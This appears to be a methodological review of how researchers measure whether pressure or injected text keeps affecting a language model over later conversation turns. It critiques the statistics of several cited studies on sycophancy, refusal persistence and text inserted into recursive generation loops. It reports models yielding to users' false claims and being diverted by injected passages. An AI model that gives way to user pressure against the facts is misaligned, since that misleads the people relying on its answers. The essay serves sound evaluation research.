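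Pairing matters because results differ much more between questions than between runs of the same question. A model might always get one capital right and another only half the time. Comparing each disturbed branch with the undisturbed branch from the same fork removes those differences. Repeating one fork can't replace testing more questions, since fifty runs about Canberra provide very little evidence about other facts.

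### Why the other branch needs a history too

It is tempting to compare the disturbed conversation with the question asked alone, but a conversation can affect performance whatever it contains.

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, put unrelated chat in front of 198 graduate-level science questions. About 4,000 tokens of it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 52.4% to 45.3%. Longer chats didn't lower it further, and it was 45.8% at 64,000 tokens. Gemini Pro's accuracy didn't fall at 4,000 tokens but fell about six points at 64,000, and Claude Haiku's hardly changed. These models date from 2024, so the figures probably don't carry over to current ones, but they show that the way accuracy changes with chat length can differ between models.

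Some apparent damage from earlier text comes from where the instructions are placed. Gemini Flash's accuracy dropped from 47.6% to 12.8% at 64,000 tokens when the earlier text consisted of quiz questions on subjects such as law and history and the instructions for answering appeared only at the top. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so many replies were probably in the wrong format. Repeating the instructions just before the final question raised accuracy to 43.8%.

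Dividing the same text into turns can change how well a model performs. In *MARS-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models a sports commentary either as a single message or spread over 20 turns. Most models did worse with the turns, although Gemini-2.5-Pro did not. The researchers suspect the markers between messages are the cause, because in one small model these markers drew a notable share of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens.

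The control branch therefore needs a neutral history, meaning harmless turns that match the disturbance in number and length. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) shows how much a careful set of controls can clarify. The researchers asked four models to write documents that left out a particular item, and counted how often the document contained a trace of the request or the revision. In one version, the user mentioned the item early in a five-turn conversation and later withdrew it. Compared with asking for the omission at the start of a single-turn conversation, this added 29 percentage points in total:

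| Change from one version to the next | Effect on the trace rate |
|---|---|
| Five turns instead of one | −2.4 points (95% interval −6.6 to +2.0) |
| The request to leave the item out moves to the last turn | +15.5 points (+10.8 to +20.2) |
| The user first introduces the item, then withdraws it | +15.9 points (+11.3 to +20.6) |

Introducing the item earlier accounts for only 15.9 of the 29 points, a little more than half. If the researchers had compared only with the single-turn version, they would have attributed all 29 points to the earlier mention. They had to test the effect of the extra turns to learn that it made no clear difference here.

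Text chosen as neutral can still shift a model's later judgments. In *AMEL* (2026), models judged a series of items, such as pieces of code, after 50 turns of earlier judgments. One control, an even mix of "yes" and "no" judgments on other items, shifted the later judgments of Llama 3.2 3B by 0.45 on the paper's bias score. Simple factual exchanges, with answers such as "Paris", shifted them less, by 0.18. Using several neutral histories would show how much the result depends on the choice.

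Neutral turns are also useful after the disturbance. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) adds neutral clarifications after a user has accepted or rejected a proposed change to a task. The task stays the same, so the researchers can track how the decision's effect changes over later turns. They study the buildup of neutral turns separately, because it could affect performance even without a decision.

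### Crossing the disturbance with the history

Suppose the researchers prepare a disturbed and a neutral version of the Canberra conversation, and ask the turn 5 question with and without the history, which gives four conditions. Each row below shows the percentage of runs we would expect to end with "Canberra" under one explanation. The figures are invented.

| Explanation | Disturbed, history kept | Neutral, history kept | Disturbed, history removed | Neutral, history removed | Interaction |
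|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disturbance still acts through the history | 60 | 97 | 98 | 98 | −37 |
| The model recovered, or the disturbance never moved it | 97 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Any long conversation lowers accuracy | 85 | 85 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| The script never sent the history | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| A notes file carries the disturbance | 60 | 97 | 61 | 98 | 0 |

The formula for the last column is:

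interaction = (disturbed kept − neutral kept) − (disturbed removed − neutral removed)

The first bracket is the carryover at turn 5. The second should be close to zero unless the disturbance reached the model by some route other than the history. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the effect that depends on the history.

Reporting the interaction alone would be a mistake, because when a notes file carries the disturbance, the interaction is zero even though the carryover is 37 points. Comparing the disturbed conversation with a fresh one would be just as wrong, because if any long conversation lowers accuracy to 85%, the difference would look like 13 points of carryover when there is none.

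The four conditions cannot distinguish between recovery, resistance and a script that drops the history, because all three produce figures close to 98% throughout. To check the script, the researchers could look at the input token count, or fork the conversation and ask a question the model can answer only from the history, such as which city the user named earlier. To tell recovery from resistance, they could ask for the capital in another fork immediately after turn 2.

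*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) comes close to this design. Three models each answered questions correctly at first. After each of four different histories, they then received the same final message, which told them to disregard earlier claims and answer from their own knowledge. A single condition without history can serve for both of the removed columns above, since the text is the same in both. The table gives correct answers first and false answers second; the remaining replies were neither.

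| History before the final message | L3b, 46 cases | DS8b, 34 cases | Q4b, 31 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 16 / 17 | 30 / 4 | 27 / 3 |
| Neutral exchange | 42 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Original question and correct answer only | 32 / 1 | 34 / 0 | 31 / 0 |
| None | 41 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 29 / 0 |

The evidence of carryover is very strong for L3b, which gave the false answer in 17 cases after the full conversation and in none after the neutral one. If the history made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 65,000 tries. The other two models differed in the same direction, but their splits of four to none and three to none would occur by chance one time in eight and one time in four. These results do not establish carryover for those models, let alone recovery.

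The estimated loss also depends on the choice of baseline. For L3b, the neutral and empty histories give almost the same result, so length does not seem to be the problem. But showing the model its own correct answer reduced its correct replies from 41 to 32, mostly because more replies were neither correct nor false. Using that condition as the baseline would have reduced the estimated loss from 26 cases to 16. The same history slightly helped the other two models.

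Removing the history can also change behaviour without improving the result. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models revised drafts in response to feedback and sometimes got stuck repeating themselves. The researchers continued from the same draft and feedback but varied how much of the earlier dialogue stayed in the context. In a pilot with 60 such cases on a GLM model, the share that escaped the repetition rose from 10.0% with the full history to 66.7% with none. Final success stayed between 0% and 5% regardless of how much history was kept. Whether a study finds strong carryover or almost none can therefore depend on whether it measures repetition or success.

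### Testing an apparent recovery with a second disturbance

Suppose both branches of the Canberra fork answer correctly in 97% of runs at turn 5. The earlier pressure may no longer matter, or it may still make the model easier to sway in a way that an ordinary question doesn't reveal. A re-exposure test could distinguish these possibilities. In turn 6, the researchers give both branches a weaker version of the original disturbance, such as "A friend of mine thinks it's Sydney", and ask for the capital again. If accuracy falls to 92% in the undisturbed branch and 75% in the other, the earlier pressure has left the model more vulnerable, lowering its accuracy after re-exposure by 17 percentage points.

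The idea comes from research on animal learning. A rat that hears a tone before each of several electric shocks soon freezes at the tone alone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction. A classic theory, the Rescorla-Wagner model, predicts that extinction erases the original association. As *The computational nature of memory modification* explains, researchers now widely accept that this is wrong, because the response can come back in several ways:

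- *Spontaneous recovery*: the response returns after time has passed. In an experiment that *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes, rats waited between 0 and 14 days after extinction, and those that waited longer showed more fear.
- *Renewal*: the response returns when the animal leaves the setting in which extinction took place, for example by going back to where it first learned the association.
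- *Reinstatement*: the response returns after a reminder. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* gives a mild threatening stimulus as an example, which makes this the closest model for the re-exposure test.

The psychologist Mark Bouton argued that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the first. On this view, normal behaviour after extinction shows that the second memory currently has more influence, not that the first is gone.

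The comparison with animals is useful but limited for a language model that keeps its history. The original words of the disturbance are still in the context, so nobody has to infer that a trace of it survives. A correction adds to those words without removing them, and may outweigh them for a while. The time between calls has no effect on the model, so the closest equivalent to the rats' delay is a series of neutral turns. The closest equivalent to renewal is a return to the topic or role in which the disturbance took place.

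The re-exposure test appears to be untried on chat models. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) is the nearest work. It trained very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict an outcome from a cue. The researchers taught the network the association alongside one context token, extinguished it alongside another, then restored the first token. In one-layer networks with standard attention, the response came back 38.8% above what the cue and the context could explain separately. Networks that instead compress the past into a running summary and correct it after errors showed no such renewal in 18 of 21 cases. The researchers attribute the difference to standard attention keeping the original tokens available. The result is consistent with the idea that a chat model could behave normally while remaining vulnerable, but a tiny network learning cues is very different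 from a chat assistant in a dispute about Canberra.

The second disturbance must be strong enough to lower accuracy in at least one branch, but not so strong that accuracy collapses in both. A pilot on separate questions can find a level that lowers accuracy only slightly in the undisturbed branch. The measure is again a difference between differences, comparing the fall in accuracy within each branch in case the two started at different levels.

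A larger reaction in the disturbed branch could simply mean that any earlier argument makes a model more compliant. Another branch, in which the user argued just as hard about something unrelated, would test that. The disturbed branch might also react less than the undisturbed one, perhaps because the model has already rejected the claim once and sticks to its answer. That would also be carryover, in a direction that an ordinary question at turn 5 would not have revealed.

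## How is persistence measured, and what can imitate it?

Comparing a disturbed branch with a neutral one gives the carryover at a single turn. Researchers often describe a whole conversation with a summary number, such as how often a behaviour repeats from one turn to the next or how soon a score returns to normal. Many of these numbers come from a single set of conversations with no matched branch, and a model with no memory can produce values that look like persistence or recovery.

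### How often a behaviour repeats

Suppose researchers label each turn by whether the model refused the request. They can then count neighbouring turns and add two probabilities:

sum = P(refuses | refused last turn) + P(answers | answered last turn)

To measure persistence, add the probability that the model refuses after a refusal to the probability that it answers after an answer. If the previous turn makes no difference and the model refuses with probability p, these are p and 1 − p, so the sum is 1. If the model always does what it did on the previous turn, the sum is 2. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives the probability of a refusal after a refusal minus the probability of a refusal after an answer. The two-by-two table of probabilities for each response given the previous one is called a transition matrix, and the sum of its diagonal is called the trace.

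In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to three open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each model and question set, they built 100 conversations of 20 turns, keeping earlier turns in the history. Each conversation moved from one question to the most similar unused one, so it stayed on roughly the same topic. They looked at refusals, sycophancy (here, going along with the user's opinion or doubts instead of the facts) and hallucination, which they defined broadly to include any wrong factual answer.

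The average sum was 1.31. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three models, and the last column comes from a later check on Llama alone.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions together | Questions shuffled | Same question compared (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a correct answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
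| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave broadly similar results on the four sets without refusals, from 0.99 to 1.40.

The sum matters because either probability can be high without any carryover. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, a model that had avoided sycophancy in one turn avoided it again 89% of the time. Simhi and colleagues count this as strong carryover, but it is only about two points above the models' overall rate of avoiding sycophancy on that set, which was about 87%.

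### When the questions do the repeating

The sum can also be high when the model answers each question with no memory of the last, because neighbouring questions resemble each other. For example, half the questions in a set might draw a refusal with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and the researchers might group similar questions together.

If the model has just refused, there is a 90% chance that the conversation is in the group that draws refusals. The chance of another refusal is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.82 for answering twice in a row, so the sum is 1.64. This is higher than any average in the table, even though the model remembers nothing. If the researchers shuffle the questions, the last reply no longer helps predict the next question, and the sum falls to 1.0.

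For a model without memory, the general formula is:

sum = 1 + Cov(p, p′) / (m(1 − m))

Here p and p′ are the refusal probabilities of two neighbouring questions, Cov is their covariance, and m is the average refusal rate. The covariance is positive when high values tend to occur next to high values. In the example, the covariance is 0.16 and m is 0.5, which gives 1 + 0.16/0.25 = 1.64.

The same problem arises in economics. Someone who was unemployed last year is more likely to be unemployed this year, either because unemployment itself makes it harder to find work or because some people face a higher risk every year. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models* credits the economist James Heckman with stressing the need to separate the two explanations, and calls the second spurious state dependence.

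The difference can be large. In the data on trade between countries in *State Dependence and Unobserved Heterogeneity in the Extensive Margin of Trade* (2020), 91.5% of the pairs that traded in one year also traded in the next, and 89.7% of those that didn't trade in one year didn't trade in the next. These rates sum to 1.81, but according to the paper, they can't be used to tell what kind of persistence is at work. *A dynamic ordered logit model with fixed effects* (2020) estimated how strongly people's ratings of their own health persist. Allowing for stable differences between people cut the estimate to about a third of its size, but persistence was still strong.

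Unlike economists, who can't observe a country without its past, researchers can ask a model a question without its history. They can send the same questions in the same order, each in a fresh context, and calculate the sum again. In the invented example, the sum would be 1.64 both times, so none of it would be carryover. Simhi and colleagues don't report such a run in their paper or its appendices. It would have taken little compute, because their models always chose the most probable next token and would have needed only one reply per question.

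They ran a check that addresses part of the problem. They drew Llama's conversations from a smaller pool of 200 questions, so that questions recurred, and kept those that appeared at least once after a turn with the behaviour and at least once after a turn without it. On the two refusal sets, the sums were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 earlier. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures average three models, but it suggests most of the apparent carryover in refusals came from the questions. The carryover in sycophancy fell much less, so more of it may be real.

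An appendix gives further evidence that the conversation history matters. For between 9% and 33% of the questions that recurred in the topic-ordered conversations, the model showed the behaviour in one conversation but not in another. Since the model did not sample at random, the different histories probably caused this. The result shows that the history can change a reply, but not that a refusal makes the next refusal more likely. On the two refusal sets, 84% and 90% of the recurring questions got the same kind of reply every time.

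Simhi and colleagues interpret the drop after shuffling, from an average of 1.31 to 1.06, to mean that changing the topic disrupts the influence of earlier turns. A mixture of questions would produce the same drop, and would also produce their finding that turns further back have a smaller but still positive influence. In the invented example, which involves no memory, a refusal one turn back raises the chance of a refusal by 64 percentage points. If the model has just refused, a refusal two turns back adds another 39.

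Simhi and colleagues also averaged the models' hidden states (the internal numbers from which a model computes the next token) at the start of refusals and at the start of answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 for hallucinations. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with larger sums, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But when they shuffled the questions, the angles hardly changed while the sums fell almost to 1. The angle therefore seems to reflect how differently a model represents refusing and answering, which doesn't require memory of earlier turns. Simhi and colleagues note that the correlation does not establish causation.

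A model of this kind can also predict accuracy well without explaining it. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated transition probabilities for repeated questioning and used them to simulate accuracy over ten turns. At turn 10 the simulation was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The simulation is useful for forecasting, but probabilities estimated from a mixture of easy and hard questions can reproduce average accuracy just as well, so the fit does not show why answers change or stay the same.

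### A score that seems to be pulled back

Some behaviour has no natural yes-or-no label, so researchers track a score and test whether it tends to return to some level. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) scored how far a model had drifted from its instructions by comparing it with a reference model, GPT-4.1. At each turn, the study calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. This measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical.

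In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. Over eight turns the user made conflicting requests, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In another task, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence did not keep growing in either task, which is a useful finding about short conversations. Dongre and colleagues went further and fitted this equation:

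D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

D(t) is the divergence at turn t. If the slope b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. Dongre and colleagues call this a restoring force and estimate the equilibrium, the level to which the divergence returns, as −a/b.

A fair die gives the same result. After a six, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one it is 2.5 higher. Regressing the change on the current roll gives a slope of −1 and an equilibrium of 3.5, even though each roll is independent of the one before.

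The slope follows from the definitions. Suppose a series has a stable average and variance σ², and the correlation between neighbouring values is ρ. Then:

b = Cov(D(t+1) − D(t), D(t)) / Var(D(t)) = (ρσ² − σ²) / σ² = ρ − 1

If the scores are independent, ρ is 0 and the slope is −1. If ρ is 0.8, so that a high score takes many turns to fade, the slope is −0.2. Any series that fluctuates around a stable average has a negative slope, and its "equilibrium" is just that average. A negative slope is therefore very weak evidence of recovery. The slope's distance from −1 is more informative because it shows whether one turn's score helps predict the next.

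| Model | Slope without reminders | Equilibrium | Slope with reminders | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 1.8 | −1.250 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.049 | 14.8 | −1.007 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.432 | 20.4 | −2.444 | 17.6 |

Four of the six slopes are within 0.25 of −1, the value that independent scores would produce. Dongre and colleagues found that the slopes' confidence intervals were entirely negative, but that only rules out a slope of zero. The slope of −2.444 is hard to reconcile with any equilibrium. Taken literally, it means each deviation is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the score would swing further from its supposed equilibrium each turn. Noise is a more likely explanation, since an eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes in score.

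Medical researchers have made similar mistakes. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which patients who started with the highest blood pressure improved most, so researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. Chance variation in the first reading contributes to this pattern, which disappeared in a more suitable analysis. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that a starting score and the change from it are always correlated, usually negatively.

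Such regressions are still useful. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, which defends their use in research on stroke patients, shows that regressing recovery on the initial impairment gives the same information as regressing the final score on the initial one, because the two slopes always add up to 1. For a language model, reporting ρ directly is simpler. But ρ can't distinguish a model that recovers within one turn from one whose score depends only on the newest message.

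The reference model, GPT-4.1, received the original goal, but it also saw the same conflicting requests and drifting conversation as the model under test. If both models gradually accepted the conversational style, the divergence between them could stay flat while both broke the rules. Dongre and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 diverged from itself by less than 0.05 over ten turns, which would make it a steady reference, but that is hard to reconcile with its estimated equilibrium of 1.8. Counting the bullet points and words in each reply would show directly whether the model still followed its instructions.

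The evidence on reminders is mixed. A reminder of the rules lowered the estimated equilibrium for the smaller Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the larger one from 14.8 to 15.7. In the shop and airline conversations, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models tested, and a language model acting as judge rated the replies 16% to 27% higher. Because these comparisons don't depend on the regression used to estimate the equilibrium, they are better evidence that reminders help.

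### Hysteresis area and recovery turn

A system shows hysteresis if its response depends on its past states as well as its current input. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so whether the heating is on at 19 degrees depends on whether the room is cooling or warming. A chat model would show hysteresis if its tone were colder towards a user who had just apologised for being rude than towards one who was never rude.

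Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, tried to give a chat agent this kind of emotional inertia. A small program outside the model kept a record of its mood, and each new prompt described that mood in words. After each turn, the program updated the mood using a word-list method that scores text as positive or negative. The script had 25 turns, with hostile messages from turn 6 and reconciliation from turn 14. Subaharan tested four versions of the agent in five runs each and calculated two measures from the mood score v:

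recovery turn = the first turn after the lowest v at which v > 0

hysteresis area = Σ (v on the way up − v on the way down)

Subaharan calculated the area by splitting the mood curve at its lowest point, stretching or squeezing the second part to match the length of the first, and adding up the gaps between the two parts.

| Version | Hysteresis area | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 | 0 of 5 runs |
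| Stored mood, no momentum | 4.36 | 5 of 5, at turn 14 |
| Moderate momentum | 6.85 | 5 of 5, at turn 14 |
| High momentum | 21.19 | 0 of 5 runs |

The zero in the first row holds "by construction", as Subaharan notes. The persistence in the other rows comes from the program, because Subaharan wrote the rules that carry the mood forward and set how strongly it resists change. The results are useful to someone designing such a program, and the paper presents them that way. They aren't evidence that a language model stays affected by an insult without one.

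Even an agent with no memory, and so no stored mood, can produce a positive area by matching the tone of each message. Suppose its mood is 0.2, 0 and −0.8 as the user becomes hostile, then −0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 as the user apologises. Subtracting the first three values from the last three in order gives gaps of −1.0, 0.5 and 1.7, so the area is 1.2. It is positive because the user ends up friendlier than at the start. A real test of hysteresis would compare replies to the same message after different histories, as a forked conversation does. Researchers can apply that test to the gap that remains after a user withdraws pressure, without using a hand-built mood.

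The recovery turn has similar problems. Both versions that recovered did so at turn 14, when the script turned friendly, so Subaharan attributes the timing to the conversation and not to the agent's internal momentum. The measure also treats zero as normal, regardless of what the agent's mood would have been in a friendly conversation. As a result, the agent with no stored mood counts as never recovering, even though its score stayed close to zero throughout and it had little to recover from. A neutral script would provide a proper baseline.

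### Choosing the cases that failed

Regression to the mean can inflate a recovery rate when researchers count only the cases that failed after a disturbance.

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) tested whether emotional language makes models worse at maths and science questions. They rewrote 900 problems in six emotional tones, such as anger and disgust, without changing the numbers, and gave them to eighteen models. Accuracy generally fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. They then used another model to rewrite the emotional versions in neutral language. In 6,388 cases, a model had solved the original problem but failed the emotional version. The models solved the neutral rewrite in 4,488 of these cases, a recovery rate of 70.3%. Each version was a separate prompt with no earlier turns, so "recovery" here means only that a model solved a reworded problem.

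A recovery rate can be high even when emotion does no damage. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, whether the wording is emotional or neutral. It would solve the original but fail the emotional version in about 90 cases. It would then solve the neutral rewrite in about 81 of those 90, giving a recovery rate of 90%.

Dokme and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the models always chose the most probable next token. This largely rules out luck in sampling, but the wording of a prompt could still affect the results by chance. A model may be so close to its limit on a problem that any rewrite can change whether it answers correctly.

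The published averages suggest that many answers changed from wrong to right. Eighteen models each answered 5,400 emotional versions, giving 97,200 answers, and the average drop in accuracy means a net loss of roughly 2,900 to 3,600 correct answers, depending on the prompting method. If 6,388 answers changed from right to wrong, about 3,000 must have changed from wrong to right. Emotional language may have helped in a few of those cases, but most were probably borderline problems. The 6,388 could include a similar number of borderline problems, many of which would have been answered correctly after any new rewording.

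As a control, Dokme and colleagues tested non-emotional paraphrases and found no systematic change in average accuracy. This is good evidence that rewording alone doesn't cause the overall drop. But the control doesn't measure how many of the 6,388 failed cases a different wording would have fixed, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

Dokme and colleagues did not include a control that tests the same failed cases with another emotional rewrite. They had five versions of their rewriting model, so they could have taken a problem that models failed in one angry version and tried a different angry version. If models solved 50% of those and 70% of the neutral rewrites, removing the emotion would account for only 20 percentage points of the 70% recovery.

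The averages over all problems avoid this selection effect and still support a benefit from neutral rewriting. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the twelve open-weight models scored 78.6% on the originals, 73.5% on the emotional versions and 77.4% on the neutral rewrites, so the rewrites regained 3.9 of the 5.1 points lost. For the six frontier models, the rewrites regained only 0.8 of the 2.3 points lost. On MultiArith, a simpler arithmetic set, the open-weight models scored slightly higher on the neutral rewrites (87.8%) than on the originals (86.6%), so rewriting may make some problems easier for reasons unrelated to emotion.

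A multi-turn study has the same problem if it follows only the conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer under pressure at turn 2, then counts the correct answers at turn 5. It needs a comparison group of neutral conversations in which the model was also wrong at turn 2. The share of those that are correct at turn 5 shows how much apparent recovery to expect without pressure.

### When the average stays flat

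Average accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change. *Firm or Fickle?* challenged GPT-4o on 700 questions over eight rounds, using messages such as "Are you sure?" and claims that an expert disagreed. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 75% in every round, which makes it look as if the model mostly ignored the challenges.

The same study also recorded the round in which each answer first changed between correct and incorrect, counting 9 for questions that never changed. The average was 6.84. If f is the share of questions that changed at least once, and m is the average round of the first change among those, then:

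9(1 − f) + m·f = 6.84, so f = 2.16 / (9 − m)

Since m can't be lower than 1, f is at least 27%, so more than a quarter of the answers changed at some point. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from about 78% before the challenges to 72% in the last round, so many answers must have changed back or been offset by changes in the other direction. For someone relying on a single answer, that is very different from a model that keeps its original answers.

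The researchers recognised that average accuracy mixes different patterns of failure and proposed a score that gives more weight to early rounds:

score = s₀ + 0.45·s₁ + 0.45²·s₂ + …

Each s is 1 if the answer in that round is correct and 0 otherwise. The weights penalise early mistakes, as intended, but make the score a poor measure of recovery. A model that gives way in round 1 and is correct in every later round scores at most 1.37, while one that holds firm in round 1 and is wrong from then on scores 1.45. The model that fails later always scores higher, even if it never recovers.

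It would be more informative to publish how many answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right in each round, and how many of the changed answers were correct at the end. The neutral branch needs the same counts.

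## What happens to apparent resilience when the memory is lengthened?

A matched neutral branch and careful statistics can show that a model is back at baseline in a late turn, but not why. In a long conversation, truncation may have removed the disturbance from the context before the final test. One way to check is to rerun the experiment with a longer memory.

### How long a disturbance stays in the context

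Suppose each turn takes 500 tokens and the program sends at most 8,000. The context then holds 8,000 / 500 = 16 turns, counting the newest. In the Canberra conversation, the user's insistence in turn 2 is in the context up to turn 17 and missing from turn 18 onwards. In general:

turns until the disturbance is gone = (W − F) / k

W is the token limit, k is the number of tokens in a turn, and F is the number of tokens taken up on every call by things such as instructions and space reserved for the reply. If F is 2,000, the insistence is no longer in the context after 12 turns.

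The oldest text drops out of the context window first, so the model loses the turns before the disturbance while the disturbance is still there. If the user's insistence came in turn 10, turn 1 would drop out at turn 17, turn 9 at turn 25, and the insistence at turn 26. A model might therefore get worse for a while as the window slides, then suddenly improve.

If truncation causes the improvement, a longer window should delay it. Let T be the number of turns the model needs to recover with the disturbance still in view. Then:

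observed recovery time = the smaller of T and (W − F) / k

The table applies this to two invented models, with 500 tokens a turn and F set to zero.

| Window | Model that never recovers by itself | Model that recovers in 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 8 turns | 8 turns |
| 8,000 tokens | 16 turns | 10 turns |
| 16,000 tokens | 32 turns | 10 turns |
| 32,000 tokens | 64 turns | 10 turns |

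With a window of 4,000 tokens, the two models look the same. Doubling the window doubles the recovery time for one model and leaves it at 10 turns for the other. Researchers can also keep the window fixed and pad each turn with harmless text to double its length. That halves the recovery time if truncation is responsible, and should change it little if the model recovers by itself.

The formula gives the earliest turn at which truncation could cause a recovery. If the model repeats in turn 10 that the capital is Sydney, that reply stays in the context until turn 25, and by then the model may have said it again. Recovery can therefore come much later than that earliest turn, or never. Changing the window length can also change accuracy even without a disturbance, so each length needs its own neutral branch.

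### Text injected into a running loop

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) varied the memory limit directly. The experiments had no user. At each of 30 steps, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a short passage, and the program added it to the context. At step 15, the program inserted text from a late stage of a different run.

To decide whether a run had changed course, Kaplanski took the last 4,000 characters of its context at each step, converted them into numbers that represent their meaning, and sorted the results into 12 clusters. A run counts as a durable departure if it changed cluster when the text arrived and was outside its original cluster at step 29, the last step.

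Even without an injection, two runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time. After an injection of 400 tokens, 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run they were paired with, so the injection raised the rate by about 32 percentage points.

In the main experiment, the program kept only the last 12,000 characters of context, or roughly 3,000 tokens. Kaplanski reports that durable departures peaked at about 36% of these runs, with the largest injection, 400 tokens. When the program kept the full history, the share rose to between 74% and 79% for injections of 1,500 tokens or more. Much of that difference comes from injection size, because Kaplanski tried the larger injections only with the full history. At 400 tokens, the share was about 36% with the shortened context and 53% with the full history.

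Even that smaller gap is doubtful evidence about memory. By the paper's counts, 69 of the 200 limited runs changed cluster at the injection, and 13 of those had returned to their original cluster by the end. That leaves 56 durable departures, or 28%. On those counts, the reported 36% can't be right, since only 34.5% of the runs moved at all.

| Runs with 400 injected tokens | Moved at the injection | Still away at step 29 | Share of moved runs still away |
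|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000-character limit (from the counts) | 34.5% | 28% | 81% |
| Full history | 68% | 53% | 78% |

Once a run had moved, it was about as likely to stay away with the memory limit as without it. The gap was already there at step 15, when the context was about 10,000 characters long and the limit had cut little or nothing, so the limit can't have caused it. The clustering is a more likely cause, because a different clustering method applied to the same texts put the share of limited runs that moved at 68.5%.

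The injected text probably hadn't dropped out of the limited runs either. Kaplanski writes that the limit removed it within 10 to 15 steps. But each step added about 650 characters, so the 14 steps after the injection added about 9,000, and the last 12,000 characters would still have included the 1,600-character injection. At that rate, it would have taken about 18 steps to disappear. By step 29, the limit had removed most of the text from before the injection.

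The runs with full history do show a lasting effect. Kaplanski's stricter measure requires a run to end in the same new cluster it entered at the injection. At 1,500 tokens, 51% of runs met it at step 29, and 53% did when Kaplanski continued the runs to step 79. With the injected text still in the context, another 50 steps made no visible difference.

Kaplanski had planned this stricter measure. The paper discloses that Kaplanski added the looser one, which gives the figures near 75%, after seeing the results. The strict figures are also less orderly. At step 29, they fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. Most of that dip had disappeared by step 79.

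The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. Large injections usually joined passages from several other runs. When Kaplanski repeated one passage to reach the same length, durable departures fell from 74–79% to 54–58%.

Kaplanski, the sole author, started the main experiment's runs from only five families of prompts. He checked the results on a second small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, but not on any other company's model. The clusters are based on what a text is about and how it reads, so a run can stay in its cluster while its claims become false.

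### Adding to the context or replacing it

Kaplanski compared three rules for building the next context:

- *Append*: the old context plus the new output, cut to the last 12,000 characters.
- *Replace*: the new output alone.
- *Dialog*: the same as append, but with each output labelled as coming from one of two speakers.

In the loops run under the replace rule, the model saw only its latest output and either paraphrased it or summarised and negated it. At step 15, the program replaced that output with the injected text, which became the entire context at step 16. Nearly every injection seemed to divert the loop, but the loop had no earlier text to return to, so the result provides almost no evidence of how easily the model is swayed.

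In a second version, the program showed the model the injected text for one step and then kept only what the model wrote. Each figure below is the share of 50 runs that ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins.

| Rule and task | Tokens injected | Text written into the context | Text shown for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append, continue the text | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Append, continue the text | 200 | 70% | 36% |
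| Replace, paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarise and negate | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Replace, summarise and negate | 200 | 92% | 12% |

In the replace loops, switching fell to between 12% and 32%. This is below the noise floor of about 35% from the append loops, so these figures are not clear evidence that the text had any lasting effect.

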